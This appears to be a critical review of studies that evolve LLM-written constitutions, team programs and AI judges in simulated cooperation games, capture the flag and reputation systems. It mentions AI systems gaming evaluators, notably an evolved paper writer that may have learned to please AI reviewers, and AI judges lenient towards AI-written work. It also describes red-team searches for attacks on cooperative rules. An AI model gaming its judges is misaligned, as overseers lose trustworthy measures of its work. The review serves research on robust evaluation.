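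Kumar and colleagues put three Blue agents and three Red agents into one public goods game. Each agent started with 100 tokens. In each of 20 rounds it could contribute any share of its tokens, punish another agent, send a message or rest. The simulation multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally.

Blue agents began with a constitution that required them to contribute at least 60 percent of their tokens and to punish anyone who gave less than 10 percent for two rounds. Red agents began with one that required them to contribute at most 15 percent, announce high contributions and defect after the third round. Over 30 generations, a language model revised the two constitutions in turn, each against the other's latest version.

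| Generation | Blue's score | Red's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.177 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.441 |
| 15 | 0.792 | 0.541 |
| 20 | 0.792 | 0.797 |
| 30 | 0.777 | 0.782 |

Each side's score was again half its productivity, plus 0.3 times survival, minus 0.2 times conflict. No agent could die in this game, so survival always added 0.3 and the highest possible score was 0.8. Both sides ended within 0.03 of that maximum. Kumar and colleagues call this a near-parity equilibrium, but scores so close to the maximum could hardly differ.

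High scores on both sides, especially Blue's, suggest that the free-riders had started to cooperate. If the three Blue agents gave everything and the three Red agents nothing, the pool would be half full and Blue would score at most 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55. A score of 0.777 requires a productivity of at least 95 percent. With equal wealth on both sides, Blue can reach this only if Red contributes about nine tenths of its tokens. This assumes that productivity, which the paper defines only as "pool utilization", refers to the whole pool. If it refers to each side's own contributions, Red's score of 0.782 leads to the same conclusion.

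The paper prints only the rules that each side started with, not the evolved rules, which would settle the question. It describes the evolved behavior as adjusting contributions according to punishment.

Red also had a reason to cooperate unrelated to punishment. In this game, "conflict" meant free-riding within one's own side, and a Red team that free-rode in every round would score at most 0.6, even with perfect productivity. The search therefore favored constitutions that made Red contribute, and the social dilemma applied only to the individual agents, who could gain by keeping their tokens.

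Runs with multipliers of 1.2, 2 and 3 ended with similar scores, between 0.767 and 0.800. Each multiplier had only one run, but luck is unlikely to explain the same outcome in four runs. This agreement doesn't strengthen the evidence for robust cooperation, because all four runs used the same scoring measure.

### An opponent that ignores its own score

In another run, Red's fitness was 1 minus Blue's score, so Red gained nothing from its own productivity. Red's agents started with rules to never contribute, to punish only cooperators and to coordinate their targets. Blue's score averaged 0.198 and never rose above 0.286.

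Survival alone is worth 0.3, so a score of 0.198 means that the free-riding rate within Blue was at least 51 percent. The cooperators had largely stopped cooperating. Blue's starting rules allowed this, since agents were to contribute less if the group's average fell below 30 percent. Red didn't need to evolve to achieve this, since its fitness was 0.822 in the first generation and 0.798 in the last. After thirty generations of revision, Blue still had no effective strategy against three agents that refused to contribute.

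The paper also lists Red's scores at five generations of this run. They range from 0.784 to 0.823, although the maximum score is 0.8 and Red's starting rules forbade contributing. All five are within 0.01 of Red's fitness in the same generation, so the table may contain a second measurement of fitness instead of the score. If they are real scores, Red can score highly without contributing, which is another reason to rely on Blue's score in the main run.

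Nine of the 30 generations were invalid. The language model had produced constitutions with syntax errors, and the search saved one as a parent, so its descendants failed too and both sides scored 0. The fitness function may have counted such a failure as a perfect attack, because 1 − 0 = 1. Kumar and colleagues have since added a check that each constitution loads.

### Attacks in the grid world

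The second environment was a grid where two teams of three, Blue and Red, gathered resources for separate projects. Agents could attack and steal, and the simulation hid which side each agent was on. Blue used the seven-rule constitution that had scored highest in the original grid experiment. Red's agents started with rules to sabotage the other side, hoard resources and protect themselves.

In this experiment, Red was meant to be an adversary and started with hostile rules, but it became a productive builder because its fitness was its own score, and harming Blue didn't raise that score. Red's score rose from 0.483 to 0.602 by generation 7, while Blue's stayed between 0.65 and 0.73. The correlation between their scores was +0.088, but it would have been negative for real adversaries.

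Kumar and colleagues then changed the fitness to

fitness = own score − opponent's score

With this target, Red could gain by building more or by damaging Blue. The table shows Red's lead over Blue, which is negative when Blue is ahead.

| Condition | Average lead over 30 generations | Lead in the last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's rules fixed | −0.27 | −0.355 |
| Blue's rules fixed, attacks need a partner | −0.66 | −0.400 |
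| Both sides evolve | −0.005 | +0.192 |
| Both evolve and see all agents' actions | – | +0.267 |
| Both evolve, but only Red sees all agents' actions | – | +0.415 |

Blue's fixed rules stayed ahead in all 30 generations of the first condition. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the rules' specific instructions, such as depositing a needed resource immediately, but Blue may have stayed ahead because Red was a weak attacker. Red trailed by 0.321 in the first generation and 0.355 in the last, so its search had made no lasting progress.

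The cooperative rules had no defense against a very simple attack. The researchers tested them against a 20-line program that moved to the nearest opponent, attacked when next to it and never gathered anything. It killed all of Blue's agents by turn 8 and reduced Blue's score to 0, which the evolved attackers never came close to doing. The program did have an advantage, because it could apparently tell allies from opponents, while the language-model agents had to work this out.

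In the second condition, a lone attack succeeded 5 percent of the time instead of 25 percent, and an attack with a teammate next to the target succeeded 60 percent of the time. Red's average deficit against Blue grew from 0.27 to 0.66. In the seven generations for which Kumar and colleagues list scores, Blue averaged 0.56, compared with 0.64 under the ordinary attack rule, while Red fell from 0.37 to −0.07. The gap widened because Red did worse. Blue seems to have gained no protection, although Kumar and colleagues see this condition as a way to protect cooperators without changing their rules.

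Once both sides evolved, their average scores were about equal, as in the pool game, but much lower. Blue's score averaged 0.08 over the seven listed generations. Equal scores can therefore mean that both sides cooperate or that each has wrecked the other's work. It is unclear how this run ended, because the paper gives 0.192 as both Red's final score and its final lead.

Seeing more than Blue seemed to help Red, the attacking team. When Red could see everyone's actions and Blue could see only its own team's, Red led in 25 of 30 generations, by as much as 0.503, and finished ahead by 0.415. When both sides saw everything, Red still finished ahead, by 0.267. Each condition was run only once, so chance could explain much of the difference between the two final leads.

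Some of the grid scores are impossible under the published formula. If conflict can't exceed 1, no score can be below −0.2, but the paper reports −0.367 for Blue, and two of Red's scores in the partner condition work out to −0.262 and −0.309. The simulation may not have capped conflict. The direction of the results could still be right, but their exact size is uncertain.

Kumar and colleagues don't claim that evolving against an opponent makes cooperative rules more robust. They haven't tested this. Doing so would require pitting the evolved rules against a new attacker and comparing the results with those of the original constitution.

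### Two evaluation runs or five

The attackers' results also showed how noisy scores can undo a specialized strategy. Blue's rules again stayed fixed, and Red's fitness was 1 minus Blue's score. Red started with five hostile rules that allowed no gathering or building.

With two simulations per candidate, Red's fitness peaked at 0.871 in generation 5 and fell to 0.508 by generation 30. The average number of rules grew from 5.6 in the first five generations to 8.6 in the last five, and Red's own score rose from 0.290 to 0.419. The language model had reintroduced productive rules that the fitness did not reward. In a longer run, fitness reached 0.917 in generation 23 and fell to 0.516 by generation 60.

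With five simulations per candidate, this decline did not occur, and the final fitness was 0.825. Averaging five simulations instead of two reduces the variance of the average score by 60%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the decline came from noise and the model's tendency to propose productive behavior. A harmless variant that scores well by chance in its two simulations can replace a better attacker, and most later proposals also move toward productive behavior.

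The same process could also make a group's rules more cooperative, if the model keeps proposing cooperative changes and the evaluator is too noisy to reject them. Running more simulations would show whether selection favors those changes. The evidence for the effect is thin because the comparison again rests on one run with five simulations and two runs with two each.

### Evolved rules and voted rules

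Niranjani and colleagues asked whether agents do better with rules found by a search or with rules they make themselves. In the grid, pool and trading games, they compared groups with no constitution, groups with an evolved one, and groups that started with no rules and voted on changes every ten rounds. Before each vote, every agent could propose up to two changes. A simple majority decided, without debate.

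| Game | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Pool | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

Each figure is an average of ten runs, for a total of 90. Another 90 runs varied the multiplier in the pool game. Evolved rules were clearly ahead in the grid and pool games. In the trading game, none of the differences was statistically significant. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that no general rule helps much there, because whether a trade is good depends on what each partner has and needs.

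The comparison favors evolution in two ways. First, the search tested its rules in many simulated games beforehand, while voting groups played the first ten rounds, a quarter of the pool game, without rules. If voting groups did as badly in those rounds as groups that never had rules, their productivity in the remaining rounds was about 0.58 instead of the reported 0.56. Evolved rules reached 0.74, so the late start explains only a small part of the gap. Second, the researchers chose the evolved constitution with the highest average over the same ten starting conditions used for its reported scores, so those scores are probably slightly too high.

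Evolved rules also gave more consistent results than voted ones. In the pool game, the standard deviation was 0.004 with evolved rules and 0.032 with voted rules. This is partly because every group with evolved rules had the same text, while each voting group wrote its own.

### Why no group voted for punishment

In 30 voting runs, no group proposed that agents pay to punish each other, although the evolved constitution for the pool contains such a rule. Niranjani and colleagues argue that groups that govern themselves are reluctant to punish their own members.

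However, 29 of the 30 groups adopted some kind of penalty. A typical rule reduced an agent's share of the resources if it contributed too little. The agents relied on the simulation to enforce these penalties, but no part of it did, so the rules failed.

Counting all 30 runs also overstates the evidence. Agents in the trading game had no action for punishing anyone, so only the other 20 runs could have produced a usable punishment rule. The published breakdown classifies rules by searching for keywords in the texts that groups adopted, so it provides less information about proposals that failed.

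The two procedures also used different instructions. The prompt for evolving the pool constitution stated that free-riding is each agent's best response, and it explained the cost of punishment and how the score is calculated. A separate prompt, for rating the candidates, told the same model to consider whether the rules used punishment strategically. The game's instructions told voting agents about punishment, but the prompt inviting proposals didn't mention it and told them to look for gaps in the rules and patterns behind the eliminations. Researchers could separate the effect of self-government from the effect of the prompt by giving both procedures the same information.

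### When contributing destroys value

The evolved pool rules went from first place to last when the multiplier fell from 1.5 to 0.75. The score could have distorted this ranking, because it measures productivity relative to what agents would earn if everyone contributed.

The published figures make it possible to calculate what the agents actually earned. If everyone contributes everything, each agent earns exactly the reference amount per round, so productivity should be 1. The evolved rules reached only about 0.75, and the Overseer explains why. It removes one agent after rounds 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the six agents collect income for 10, 20, 30, 40, 40 and 40 rounds. That is 30 rounds on average, or 75 percent of the full 40. Since the reference amount is 10m tokens, the average income of an active agent per round is

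income = productivity × 10m × 40/30

| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules | If all keep everything | If all contribute everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 14.8 | 10 | 15 |
| 1 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 |

The ranking at a multiplier of 0.75 therefore reflects a real difference in earnings. Agents with evolved rules earned 7.5 tokens per round, less than either other group and a quarter less than the 10 they could have earned by keeping everything. Measuring productivity against 10 tokens instead of 7.5 would change the scores to about 0.38 for evolved rules, 0.41 for no rules and 0.43 for voted rules. The order would stay the same because all three are divided by the same amount. But the evolved rules' score would then fall from 0.47 to 0.38 when the multiplier dropped, so the damage would be visible without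 a comparison group.

In the middle row, where the multiplier is 1, contributing moves tokens between agents without changing the total, so every group should earn 10 tokens per agent. Groups without rules earned only 8.7. Punishment is the only action that destroys tokens at this multiplier, and each token spent on it destroys four. These groups' scores are also slightly lower than productivity and survival alone would give, which again points to punishment, so the appendix can't be right that conflict was zero in all these runs.

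Even at a multiplier of 1.5, groups without rules did worse than if no agent had ever contributed or punished. The evolved rules therefore helped both by increasing contributions and by reducing what agents wasted on punishment. At a multiplier of 1, only the reduction in waste still helped.

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that voted rules adapt to the incentives because voting agents know the multiplier. At a multiplier of 0.75, voting groups earned slightly more than groups without rules. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.037), but not after correction for the number of comparisons. Both kinds of group earned well below the 10 tokens available.

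The search had little chance of finding a more flexible rule. Because the multiplier was always 1.5, "contribute only if the pool returns more than it takes in" would have produced the same behavior as "contribute everything" in every test. The added condition would not have increased fitness, so selection would not have preserved it. Niranjani and colleagues suggest evolving a constitution first and then letting agents amend it, but they haven't tried this. Another option is to vary the game during the search.

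### Opponents that change during the search

An evaluator can change during a run. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, evolved programs for a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of three boats. A team scores by carrying the other side's flag to its own corner, and a boat can tag opponents in its own team's territory. Each program was 500 to 1,700 lines long and controlled a whole team.

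A program's fitness was a weighted average of its results against a pool of opponents:

fitness = w₁ × result against opponent 1 + w₂ × result against opponent 2 + …

The evaluator changed in two ways as the programs improved. Every new champion joined the pool, so later candidates had to beat the earlier champions as well as the original opponents. When progress stalled, the system doubled the weight of the opponent that the champion did worst against and reduced the other weights in proportion. With five opponents at 0.2 each, the hardest opponent's weight rises to 0.4 and the others fall to 0.15. If the same opponent remains the hardest, the next doubling raises its weight to 0.8 and lowers the others to 0.05. Its weight can't double again because the weights have to add up to 1.

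Keeping old champions matters because these games can be circular, like rock-paper-scissors. If a search tests candidates only against the latest opponent, they can lose skills needed against earlier ones. The two constitutions in the pool game evolved this way, each against the other's current version.

Three games per opponent were also too few to identify the champion reliably. In preliminary tests, scores from three games had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games. Li and colleagues therefore used three games for a rough ranking and 20 to confirm the best candidates.

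They compared their system, FAMOU, with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which kept the opponents fixed. The table shows the share of games won in three runs of each system, all using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| System | Against opponents used in the search | Against unfamiliar opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

ShinkaEvolve's programs did slightly better than the other systems' against the opponents they had evolved against, but lost most games against new ones. A FAMOU program won the hardware round-robin at a 2026 competition and came third in the simulated event. The comparison gave each system 400 iterations but did not equalize computing time, so FAMOU's extra games may explain some of its advantage.

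It is less clear which change helped. Li and colleagues removed one component at a time, running each reduced version once with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The full system scored 0.521 on a measure that combines wins and winning margins. The score was 0.450 without the evolving opponents, 0.424 without the changing weights, 0.385 without the 20-game tests, and 0.432 without any of the three. Only the drop from removing the 20-game tests exceeds the standard deviation across three runs of the full system, which was 0.108. If that result holds up, adding champions to the pool helps little when they are selected largely by chance.

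All three boats in a team ran the same program, and the team's result determined the program's fitness. The study therefore tests cooperation under outside pressure, but it doesn't show whether a team could resist a member that exploited the others. A similar evaluator for the pool game could include past free-riders among the partners and use several multipliers.

### Judges that change during the search

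In capture the flag, the agents faced changing opponents under fixed rules for winning. Changing the judge is riskier, because agents and judge could drift together towards results that score well but are worth little. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit this. Its system evolves agents that write code, papers or proofs, together with AI judges that grade the work.

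The search is divided into periods, and the same judge grades all agents throughout each period. Meanwhile, the search develops rival judges and tests them on examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the judge only if it does better on these examples. If one does, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old judge, since scores from two judges aren't comparable.

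To avoid promoting a judge that was just lucky, the system estimates each judge's accuracy cautiously, using the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. Eight correct answers out of ten give an estimate of about 0.53, while 80 out of 100 give about 0.73.

The best evolved coder passed 82.1 percent of programming tasks that the search had not used, compared with 75.0 percent for a coder from a search with fixed evaluation. The evolving judge supplemented the coding tests rather than replacing them. The evidence is weaker for papers and proofs, which have no such tests. The best evolved paper writer raised the average acceptance rate among four AI reviewers from 21.8 to 40.5 percent. No human reviewers read the papers, so it is unclear whether the writer learned to write better papers or to please AI reviewers. On proofs, the evolved system had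 the best average grade, 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for an existing hand-built system. Without the search's own judge on the panel, the two were nearly equal, at 4.03 and 4.08.

Judges can also be lenient towards work by other AI systems. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluation accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To counter this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that each replaced judge had accepted and rewarded new judges for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human papers at similar rates. It agreed with the human decisions 80 percent of the time, somewhat less often than the lenient reviewer did. The method treats every collected paper as deserving rejection, so it would also reward judges for rejecting a good one.

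A judge of cooperation would also need reliable examples. Incomes can provide them in the pool game, but where agents bargain or share information, people would first have to agree on which outcomes count as cooperative.

### Evolved attacks on reputation rules

Researchers can also use evolution to search for ways to break a rule meant to sustain cooperation. Reputation is an obvious target because agents can fake it. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, proposes using evolution to test the reputation system of a network where researchers publish and assess papers. This test is only planned, but Prost has simulated fixed attacks, such as groups of fake accounts, rings of accounts that praise each other and floods of generated papers.

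The main proposal is to rank an account by its weakest signal instead of by their average. Suppose an account scores 40, 90 and 90 on three signals. If fake accounts raise one of the 90s to 100, the average rises from 73 to 77, but the minimum stays at 40. In the simulations, all three attacks lowered the attacker's rank under the minimum rule once they went beyond a small scale, while fake accounts raised it under the average. But the minimum rule ranked honest accounts less accurately.

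Fixed attacks don't show what an attacker could achieve by adapting. In the planned test, a genetic algorithm will evolve 200 strategies for 100 generations. Each strategy divides an attacker's resources among several kinds of attack and honest work. Its fitness is

fitness = gain in rank − κ × cost

where κ sets how much the attacker cares about the cost. At κ = 0, only the gain in rank counts. The minimum rule passes if the best evolved attack gains less than 5 rank points and at most a third of what the best attack gains under the average. Prost will rerun the best strategies on 30 new sets of starting conditions, because the highest score in a noisy search is usually too high.

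A rule may look robust only because the search for attacks was poor, a problem that made the grid experiment hard to interpret. The plan also addresses this problem. Before trusting a low gain under the minimum rule, Prost requires the search to rediscover attacks known to work. Against the average, for example, it must find a way for a newcomer to gain at least 40 rank points with fake accounts. The attackers evolved in the grid world would have failed this check, since they never matched the 20-line program. Even if the search passes, Prost will treat the best attack it finds as a lower bound on what attackers can do.
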